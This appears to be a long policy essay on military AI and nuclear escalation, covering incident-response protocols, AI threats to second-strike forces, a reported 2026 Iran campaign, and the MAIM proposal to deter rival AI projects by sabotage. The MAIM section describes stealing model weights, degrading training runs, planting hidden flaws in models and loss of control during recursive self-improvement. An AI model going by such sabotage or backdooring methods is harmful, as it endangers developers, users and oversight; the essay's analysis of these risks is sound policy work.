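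The article proposes a military version of the stock-market circuit breaker. States would measure escalation by, for example, the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or scale back offensive action when the measure rose too quickly, while surveillance continued. But no authority can stop two armed forces together, as a stock exchange can stop buyers and sellers. The article also concedes that an aggressor might reach its goals without tripping the breaker. An attacker might also trip it on purpose before striking.

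A state can reduce these dangers by having its breaker suspend attacks but not self-defence. It can also use small breakers, as the markets did after 2010, each covering for instance a single strait or type of vessel, so that a false alarm does not halt a whole fleet. Software could safely trip such a breaker, because a mistaken pause does little harm while defences still work, but only people should be able to end the pause.

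Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss adding automated "firebreaks" to their command systems to stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Unlike a circuit breaker, which suspends activity temporarily, a firebreak would be permanent. It could be a separate system that holds a list of satellites, command posts and launchers with nuclear roles, and rejects any order to attack them unless political leaders approve the order. This would fail if the list was out of date, which is likely because states hide such information from one another.

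The conditions for ending retaliation should be events that both sides can observe, such as a recall, a payment or a week without another attack. AI can monitor these events. Ending retaliation, the last step, fails if the conditions require a humiliating confession or if one minor incident during the pause restarts the whole process.

### An autonomous vessel sinks a patrol boat

Suppose an autonomous vessel from Country A sinks a patrol boat from Country B in waters that both claim, killing eight people. B's radar recorded the vessel's approach, so B knows it belongs to A. But the vessel may have mistaken the boat for an attacker, a third party may have jammed its sensors, a local commander may have exceeded orders, or A's government may have ordered the attack. The table shows how events might unfold without a protocol and with one.

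| Time after the sinking | Fast, unscripted response | Graded protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | B's nearby ships sink the vessel and two others of its type | B's ships rescue survivors and fire only if the vessel attacks again |
| 20 minutes | A's other vessels fire back automatically and damage a frigate | B classifies the incident by its deaths and calls A, whose duty officer replies that A is investigating |
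| 1 hour | B destroys the coastal station that controls A's vessels | A recalls vessels of that type, and B watches them leave |
| 6 hours | A raises its nuclear alert, because the station also relayed orders to its missile submarines | B's head of government authorises seizure of the vessel responsible, and B announces that it plans nothing further |
| 3 days | Each side fears that the other is about to strike first | The pause ends, A pays compensation and shares its findings, and B declares the matter closed |

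The outcome in the middle column is not inevitable. The loss of the American drone in 2023 did not lead to an exchange of fire, and Shugart thinks states may find it easier to step back when they lose machines rather than people. But the patrol boat in this case had a crew. Shugart also argues that naval war in the missile age favours the side that attacks effectively first, which makes waiting dangerous if a real attack has begun.

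A similar chain of events occurred in 1940. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. But the two countries were already at war, so Britain might not have believed an explanation even if Germany had offered one.

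The protocol also carries a risk for B, because the pause gives A three days to bring up more ships if A ordered the attack. B should use that time to disperse its forces and strengthen its defences. If evidence of an order emerges later, B can still move to the higher limit on its menu. If A does not answer the call, B should seize the vessel and keep calling. B should not treat silence as a confession, because A's government may need days to agree on a reply.

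### Testing the design

A rival may try a series of attacks that are each too small to trigger a response. If a state uses force only after losing three uncrewed vessels in one day, a rival could sink two a day and destroy 60 in a month without triggering a response. Adding a limit of five losses in 30 days would trigger one on the third day. The state could announce that it keeps a running total without revealing the exact limit. Repeated accidents should count too, although the annual review is a better place to deal with them than the response menu.

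Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are harder to deal with. Sun argues that separating the two is often technically infeasible, and would rather help decision-makers judge in real time what it means when such a system becomes active. The menu can rule out known dual-use targets, but this gives a rival an incentive to shelter conventional weapons beside nuclear ones. Allowing defence against any weapon the rival launches would reduce that incentive but not remove it. When a target's role is uncertain, choosing a different one is safer.

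No measure of proportion is neutral between unequal forces. A state with ten vessels that loses one has lost a tenth of its fleet, while a state with 200 has lost only half a percent. If the smaller state replied by destroying an equal share of its rival's fleet, it would sink 20 vessels for one, which the rival would see as a major escalation. An absolute limit on the number of targets is easier to understand, and compensation can make up some of the difference. The weaker side may still refuse to take part, especially if it doubts its second-strike capability and is therefore tempted to automate retaliation. It may also fear that a pause will give a stronger opponent time to bring up reinforcements.

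The need for secrecy limits how much a state will reveal after an accident. Lamberth and Scharre cite a basic dilemma of arms control, which is that the openness needed to reassure a rival may also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit. If B seized the vessel in the example, it would gain evidence but also access to A's technology, so A might prefer to sink the vessel. Under the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, so the two countries would have to agree on an exception.

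A less intrusive option is for each state to send its rival a digital fingerprint of every minute of its sealed logs. After an incident, the owner could reveal only the relevant minutes. The rival could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered those entries since, but not that they were true in the first place. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange documents about how they test military AI, but not the code. CNAS points out that such exchanges might help a rival build more effective weapons as well as safer ones.

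Leaders may also abandon the protocol. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Agreements on the border between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, although Shugart thinks they may have kept the death toll down. Rules are especially weak if following them is dangerous. Before the First World War, the law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships, and Germany stopped complying partly because surfacing exposed its submarines to attack.

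Lamberth and Scharre find that states have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules with exceptions, so a simple promise not to strike land targets might last longer than a detailed scale of damage. The protocol should also let leaders depart from it, but require them to record why and tell the other side. A rival who knows the protocol will notice a departure and probably treat it as deliberate. This makes a warning clearer, but a leader who gives in to public anger may cause more alarm than if there had been no protocol.

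### What one state can adopt alone

Some parts of the protocol help even if the rival adopts none of them. A state can make itself less likely to overreact or cause an accident by classifying incidents, setting levels of authorisation, installing firebreaks and putting circuit breakers on its own weapons. It can also declare that its uncrewed ships will follow the existing rules for crewed ones. Shugart suggests that the United States do this, alone or with allies, but warns that China might be suspicious of rules that the United States adopted first.

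A published menu of responses and a pause can also work when only one state adopts them, but less reliably. They reassure a rival only if it believes the state will follow them, and a hostile rival may use the pause to prepare another attack. A state acting alone should therefore keep its pauses short and its defences active.

Hotlines, shared definitions, message authentication and exchanges of logs require both states to cooperate. A state acting alone can still staff its end of a hotline around the clock and authorize the duty officer to reply. It can also prepare to recall all vessels of a type within an hour, which a rival can check for itself.

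## How AI could change confidence in nuclear retaliation

A government can justify pausing after an incident only if it believes its nuclear forces would survive the delay. AI could weaken that belief by making a disarming strike look possible, even if no rival could carry one out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A state with that impression would keep its forces ready to launch at shorter notice and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously.

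A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, because a few surviving weapons could still destroy cities. The table shows an attacker's chance of destroying every launcher if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all of 10 | Chance of destroying all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
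| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small arsenals are therefore much more exposed than large ones. Assuming that launchers fail independently favours the defender, though, since one flaw in a communication link they all share could disable them together.

### Finding launchers and hitting them

Mobile missile launchers survive by moving and hiding. Horowitz describes how AI could help find them. Drones would watch large areas continuously, and algorithms would combine their video with other intelligence to follow launchers almost in real time.

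An attacker that finds a mobile launcher still has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be almost 7 km away after ten minutes, anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is about 1,260 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 2 km, the attacker needs at least a dozen warheads per launcher after ten minutes and more than 100 after half an hour. Roads and terrain reduce these numbers, and a drone that keeps the launcher in sight and redirects the weapon in flight removes most of the problem. But the drone has to survive over defended territory, and the attacker has to succeed against every launcher in the country at the same time. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, except perhaps when the victim had no reason to expect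 an attack and was not trying to hide its launchers.

### Tracking submarines

A state could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect missile submarines as they pass. AI could pick out a submarine's sound from background noise and choose where to search. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, set out to collect data about the oceans and train AI to track submarines better than people do.

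Better software does not remove the physical limits on tracking submarines with underwater drones. A drone has to be quiet, stay at sea for a long time and fit its own power supply in a small hull. When it finds a submarine, it has to report the position, but radio barely travels through seawater. According to Horowitz, even watching British and Chinese submarines, which must use known passages, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

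An attacker also needs more than brief detection. Suppose it can track each submarine 80% of the time, and a state has three at sea. If the gaps in tracking are independent, the attacker knows where all three are only about half the time, and its leaders would have to be ready to strike during one of those periods. A state with only one submarine at sea has less protection, because an attacker that has destroyed the others in port has to find only that one.

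### Attacking command networks and missiles before launch

A cyberattack on NC3 might stop a state from retaliating without destroying any of its weapons. AI could help attackers find weaknesses and adapt as defenders respond. But rehearsing on the real network would risk discovery, and an engineer who notices the intrusion may repair the weakness. Attackers also have to disable the backups, and they cannot be sure beforehand that no launch order will get through.

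A cyberattack can cause a nuclear crisis even if the attacker has another purpose. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in 2025 that an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system shared by conventional and nuclear forces could cause the same alarm as a physical attack on that system.

"Left of launch" operations, which attack missiles before they are launched, need access and timing. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, and credits such operations with setting back North Korean missile tests. Spoiling tests over several years is much easier than disabling a whole force on one day. When a later American review included such attacks in its missile defence plans, Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

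The attacker also has to know when a launch is coming. Rhombus Power, an American company that sells AI forecasts to the military, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 78% were accurate. That rate is almost no guide to how well it could predict a nuclear launch, because a program that predicted "no launch" every day would have been right every day since 1945. Forecasts can also calm a crisis. Rhombus says it helped defuse one between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for a nuclear launch, though it might have looked like it.

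### Killing leaders and winning too quickly

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 that included the most serious recent attempt to disable a state by killing its leaders. According to Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours*, the first wave of strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior commanders meeting in his compound in Tehran. Israeli spies had reportedly hacked nearby street cameras.

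Iran still retaliated. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that after its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, Iran planned who would replace commanders if they were killed. It also gave provincial commanders more power to act alone, an approach called "mosaic" defence. Western intelligence agencies judged that the killings impaired political decision-making but that the government stayed unified. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Iran at the end of November as ruled by Khamenei's son and still attacking American forces.

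Iran could decentralise at fairly low risk because it had no nuclear weapons, and a provincial commander who fires a conventional missile by mistake does limited damage. Decentralising nuclear forces in the same way would mean predelegating launch authority to many commanders, which would increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

A very fast conventional war could push states the same way. Horowitz describes leaders who fear losing so quickly that they would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might adopt launch on warning or predelegation to avoid being caught unprepared. But nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so losing faster does not necessarily weaken deterrence. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command links.

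### What the Iran campaign revealed

Officials have confirmed that AI helped run the American part of the campaign, but have not confirmed how much difference it made. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any systems.

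The role of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays an anonymously sourced account that Maven, using Claude, suggested, located and ranked hundreds of targets. A Reuters report quoted in The Statesman's *War by algorithm* said Claude was in use but it was unclear how. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Officials blamed outdated maps for the strike on the school in Minab, and it is also unclear whether AI contributed.

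The pace of the campaign is better documented. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* cites the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who compares the campaign with the war against Islamic State. The American-led coalition in that war took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes, and the United States carried out as many in Iran in four days.

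Within two weeks, American commanders reported that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90%. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann thought image-recognition software might partly explain the strikes' success against launchers. But the fall in attacks was a poor measure of how many launchers the strikes had destroyed. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) quoted a US official as saying that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. President Trump had said that 18% or 19% of the missiles remained.

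Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) gives similar intelligence figures, which the White House rejected, and explains part of the gap. The United States was short of bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so it sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. Iran then regained access to about 90% of its underground sites. The war also used up about 1,100 stealthy long-range cruise missiles, nearly as many as the United States has left, and factories produce weapons much more slowly than AI can list targets for them.

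An attacker that is unsure how many weapons exist cannot know that it has found them all, and nobody seems to have known how many missiles Iran had. Estimates put its prewar stock at about 2,500 ballistic missiles. By mid-April it had reportedly fired at least 1,850, which would leave no more than 650. But 70% of the estimated prewar stock would be 1,750. Either the prewar estimate was too low, Iran assembled missiles very quickly, or the figures count different things. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that in November, American intelligence agencies estimated the stock at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence.

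Two of the world's strongest air forces bombed Iran for more than five weeks with help from AI, and most of its mobile launchers survived. Nuclear-armed states could take some comfort from this, because a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy a much larger share of launchers within minutes. But an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could destroy tunnels that conventional bombs only sealed. A launcher sealed in a tunnel also cannot fire until somebody digs it out, and the attacker may bomb the site again before then.

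Other lessons are more worrying. The attackers found and killed a head of state in their first strike, which gives other leaders a reason to hide, delegate or automate. Attackers may also overestimate their success, as the gap between Trump's figure and the intelligence suggests. In a war with a nuclear power, a president who wrongly believed that only a fifth of its missiles were left might think it safe to attack the rest. The former American official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

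### Horowitz on trust and confidence

In Horowitz's account of how trust in AI develops, the first stage is the most dangerous. Leaders think a new technology works better than it does, and they stop looking for errors. A government might then rely on an unproven warning system, or take risks in a crisis because it believes its AI can find the enemy's launchers.

Accidents and disappointments then reduce trust while the technology continues to improve, until people trust it less than they should. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading ones were ready for use. In a nuclear crisis, such distrust could lead officers to ignore a system that would have exposed a false alarm. In the last stage, people learn from experience how much trust the technology's performance justifies. Horowitz calls the three stages the automation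 bias, trust gap and calibrated periods.

Different uses of AI can be at different stages, and not every technology goes through all of them. Slightly too much distrust may also be useful in missile warning, by guarding against automation bias. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm is strong enough for militaries to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Very slow progress would make them wait to deploy it, and very fast progress might fix the flaws sooner. But with fast progress, crews who have learned one model's weaknesses may receive a new model every few months and have to start again.

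Horowitz's second claim is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to accept an unreliable AI system for the sake of speed or endurance. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more to gain from automatic warning, uncrewed nuclear platforms or automatic retaliation. Distrust of their own soldiers gives autocrats another reason to adopt such systems.

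This predicts that the United States will be cautious in nuclear command, and senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic. Russia should be more willing to take risks, because it sees its conventional forces as weaker and so may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz thinks this could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, should be the most tempted, since they may see their forces as highly vulnerable. For them, an uncrewed vessel that can stay at sea for months might even make retaliation more certain.

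The prediction for China is mixed. Horowitz does not assess how confident China is in its second strike, but he suggests that Leninist states such as China are especially prone to centralising control through AI. SIPRI attributes China's nuclear build-up partly to fear that advanced American conventional weapons could threaten its deterrent. If the build-up relieves that fear, Horowitz's main argument implies that China would become more cautious, even though its political motive for centralising would remain.

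Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has gone further than any other state towards an uncrewed nuclear weapon. Horowitz can explain this by Russia's weaker conventional forces, but if that explanation is right, confidence in a second strike is not enough to predict what a state will do. He accepts that only future evidence can settle the question.

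The theory is also incomplete, because confidence in its second strike may keep a state from automating its nuclear command but does not stop it from using AI to search for another state's launchers. The United States can avoid such automation and still frighten China or North Korea into taking the risks that Horowitz fears.

### CSIS's crisis games

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis worse. They ran games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. One randomly assigned group received intelligence about how far Purple used AI, while the other knew only that Purple had AI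 of unknown capability.

Purple's moves were fixed in advance and grew more severe over three rounds. In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then launched a limited missile attack on Green's ally. In the last round, it carried out widespread conventional strikes, including on Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

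The two groups did not differ significantly in how severely they responded in the first round or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation later. In the last round, however, players who did not know Purple's AI capability chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued that a decisive blow would make up for their lack of information and prevent something worse. Players who had the information preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

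Informed players considered attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to slow the crisis down, while the other players preferred to hit weapons. Some players warned that if they cut Purple's communications, its AI would give worse advice because its information would be out of date. CSIS likewise warns that blinding a rival could set off an automatic system like Perimeter.

CSIS takes the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the games are too small to support this. With about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The researchers also made at least six comparisons. If these were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one appeared significant by luck, so the finding of a stronger conventional response also needs confirming. CSIS wants more participants, including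 more from outside the United States, and a wider range of AI capabilities.

Both states in the games also had a second-strike capability, so the games tested how people behave when they are unsure about a rival's AI but sure they can retaliate. Nobody had to decide what to do if the rival's AI might have found all of Green's submarines.

### SIPRI's escalation pathways

SIPRI examines how AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear war. One way is through decision-support software, which may describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions. Even software that only describes a situation can push a leader towards escalation through what it emphasises. Prediction is more reliable for physical events, such as where a missile will land, than for an opponent's intentions.

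AI could also change confidence in nuclear retaliation by improving the conventional weapons and sensors that could be used to destroy nuclear forces. As these improve, the state that owns them may become bolder, and the state they threaten may feel pressure to fire first. Both reactions are more likely when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, such as Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire either type of missile.

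The danger of either pathway depends on the states involved. SIPRI sees more risk from bad AI advice in Russia and the United States, where forces can launch within minutes, than in China and India, which usually store warheads separately from launchers. India and Pakistan have very little warning time because they are neighbours. Several layers of human authorisation may catch an error that a single leader would miss.

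SIPRI expects the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to survive for now, but smaller forces to become more exposed. Attacks on nuclear-related targets do not always lead to nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against its strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. But Russia has many other ways to retaliate, and a state with only one bomber base might have shown less restraint. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also explicitly includes drones among the aerial attacks that might justify nuclear use.

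### How secure forces, restraint and protocols interact

A state can follow a response protocol more easily if its nuclear forces are secure, because it loses little by waiting. If a rival can destroy 1% of the state's remaining launchers each day, the state loses about 3% of them during a three-day pause. At 30% a day, it loses about two-thirds, and no sensible government would wait. A protocol should therefore let the pause end at once if attacks on nuclear forces continue.

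Some ways of protecting forces undermine the other two measures. Sending launchers out of their bases during a crisis makes them harder to hit but can look like preparation to fire. Hiding nuclear missiles among conventional ones makes it harder for a rival to avoid hitting the nuclear ones. Predelegation allows retaliation even if leaders are killed, but a local commander may not respond as the published protocol says. Quieter submarines and better backup communications cause fewer of these problems, although they take years to build.

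Restraint in targeting can reassure a rival sooner, but only if the rival can see it. A state can visibly keep its underwater drones away from a rival's submarine patrol areas, but it cannot easily prove that it is not tracking nuclear mobile launchers, because the satellites and software that find conventional launchers also find nuclear ones. Both groups in the CSIS games wanted more surveillance during the crisis, though some players feared that Purple would misread it. A state is therefore most likely to believe a promise not to attack its nuclear forces if it thinks it would survive a broken promise.

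A protocol can also make a nuclear force less secure. Suppose a state with 50 launchers promises to answer each loss with one conventional strike. A rival willing to accept 20 such strikes could destroy 20 launchers without triggering a larger response, and the remaining 30 would be easier to eliminate in one attack. The state must therefore keep a running total of losses to its nuclear forces, and it should announce that its usual limit on retaliation no longer applies once that total becomes serious.

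States that are unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack most need their rivals to show restraint, but they have the least incentive to show it themselves. Horowitz expects them to be less willing to sign agreements that require human control of nuclear launches. A state with large, secure forces can more easily make the first concession. For example, it could give up attacks on a rival's nuclear command links without losing its own ability to retaliate.

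## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

If a state fears that a rival's AI will one day find its submarines or disable its command network, it can protect them or try to stop the rival from building the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a standing threat to sabotage rivals' AI projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. MAIM is the best-known plan for using a graded, announced threat to prevent a shift in power that AI itself would cause.

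### The reasoning behind the threat

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most dangerous route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous gap in capability.

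Rivals would be in danger whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI. If it did, it might develop weapons that defeat their nuclear deterrents, and they could not rely on its promises of restraint. If it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even the state's allies would have reason to object.

They also think rivals could stop such a project. It would need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government that knows this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, because the project itself triggers the response, and compare it to American efforts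 to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### From espionage to open hostilities

The proposed escalation ladder begins with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. Spies might also copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on the essay that theft is arguably also sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

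The next step in escalation is covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the possibility of hiring criminals to damage a data centre's cables or power supply. A saboteur might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or just claim to have done so. Either could make the owner afraid to use the model for military work.

The next steps up are open cyberattacks on AI projects, then physical attacks on data centres. The top step is wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's own list includes assassinating researchers and a nuclear attack on the United States, with weapons exploded high above the country to destroy electronics nationwide.

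Starting on a low rung gives the target a chance to stop and lets the attacker show its resolve. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, points out that the attacker may also need to try mild measures to learn whether they are enough. Every rung except the top one works mainly by making the project fail. The top rung punishes the target state in other ways, which MIRI considers more likely to cause uncontrolled escalation.

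Covert sabotage makes a poor warning, however, because engineers may blame a failed training run on a software bug, or the government may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who would carry it out. But they also expect early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which can work only if the rival recognises the attack as sabotage and knows what prompted it. A saboteur who wants to send that message would have to give up some secrecy, perhaps by complaining privately at the same time.

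### Keeping the threat limited

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make the threat more stable. One is to make readiness common knowledge, so that each side knows the other is able and prepared to sabotage its projects, and knows that this is mutually understood. Without that common knowledge, a leader might race ahead, believing nobody would respond, or mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

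States would also distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that a data centre running consumer services did not become a target. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance. Inspections, some perhaps done by AI, and checks on where chips are would eventually replace some of the spying.

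MIRI considers the plan for inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need them to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states start with espionage and existing means of sabotage, and expect the resulting pressure to make verification attractive. That could work if spies can initially learn enough to tell when sabotage is justified.

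Inspectors would also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show what an AI system will be able to do.

American advocates would also have to persuade China that the restraint is mutual. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official who reads this may conclude that the United States wants to limit China's projects and keep its own lead.

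### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to decisive superiority |
| What can rivals see? | Missile launches, usually within minutes | Chips, buildings and power use, but much less of the software |
| How long do the effects last? | Destroyed cities take decades to rebuild | The project may resume after weeks, months or years |
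| Who gains by moving first? | Neither side, if both can retaliate | The saboteur, or a developer who finishes before the attack |
| Would the target treat it as war? | A war has already begun | Possibly after a cyberattack, probably after a missile strike |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, which worked even though its assumptions never fully held. This is a reasonable answer to critics who demand that retaliation be certain. But any threat still needs a trigger that both sides can recognise and consequences severe enough to deter.

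### Recognising a dangerous project

Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke an attack. It may do so through ordinary work, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say the early stages of recursive self-improvement are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering.

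A red line at *fully* autonomous research may therefore come too late. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research runs ten times as fast. At 99% it runs 100 times as fast, yet the project remains below the line because people still do some of the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. They note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line lies. They expect continuing talks to clarify what each state will tolerate. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily, but states would have to give up many more benefits of AI.

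Even if states agree on a line, spies may misjudge who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres reveal little about new algorithms or better use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. False alarms are also possible, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a race to superintelligence.

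Most alarms could be false, as with missile warnings. If 10 of 200 large computing projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those and 10% of the others, only 9 of the 28 flagged projects (about 32%) are dangerous. A government that considered foreign domination ten times as bad as the consequences of sabotage would still attack all 28, because it would think an attack worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 10%.

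A fast recursion may also leave no time for sabotage. If spies need two months to notice a recursion and leaders need another month to agree on a response, a six-month recursion leaves three months for sabotage, and a three-month one leaves none. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would at least give states a reason to accept more transparency.

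### Whether sabotage would last

Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version, so MIRI expects tampering to delay a project rather than end it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and belongs to many organisations, which could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

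A high chance of failure may not deter a state that expects an enormous prize. For example, if ordinary AI is worth 10, superintelligence adds 100, and a sabotaged project loses both, then a state that holds back keeps 10, while one that races gets 110 if it succeeds. Racing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above about 9%, so sabotage would have to stop more than nine projects in ten to deter it. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even if sabotage were less likely to succeed, but others might gamble because they fear a rival will build superintelligence first.

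Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objected that a state loses about as much by halting development as by being sabotaged. If holding back meant giving up ordinary AI too, the 10 in the example would become zero, and racing would look worthwhile however small the chance of success. The threat therefore depends heavily on letting a state that avoids the most dangerous research keep the rest of its AI.

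Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even if the rival continues its programme. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real, but they only slow the rival down, and stopping it permanently would require repeated attacks or an agreement.

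### The first move, and the risk of nuclear war

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a permanent threat to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike costs *I* to carry out, disarms the victim with probability π, and brings retaliation that does damage *D* if it fails. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth

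*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize has to be worth 9,100 when the strike has a 10% chance of working, but only about 122 when it has a 90% chance. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to human-level AI would dominate the loser completely and leave it unable to retaliate, so it concludes that the race lacks the protection of a secure second strike.

Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. States can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on a large arsenal might leave dozens of warheads intact. If Delaney is right, a state that lost the AI race would keep its deterrent and have less reason to risk war over a rival's AI.

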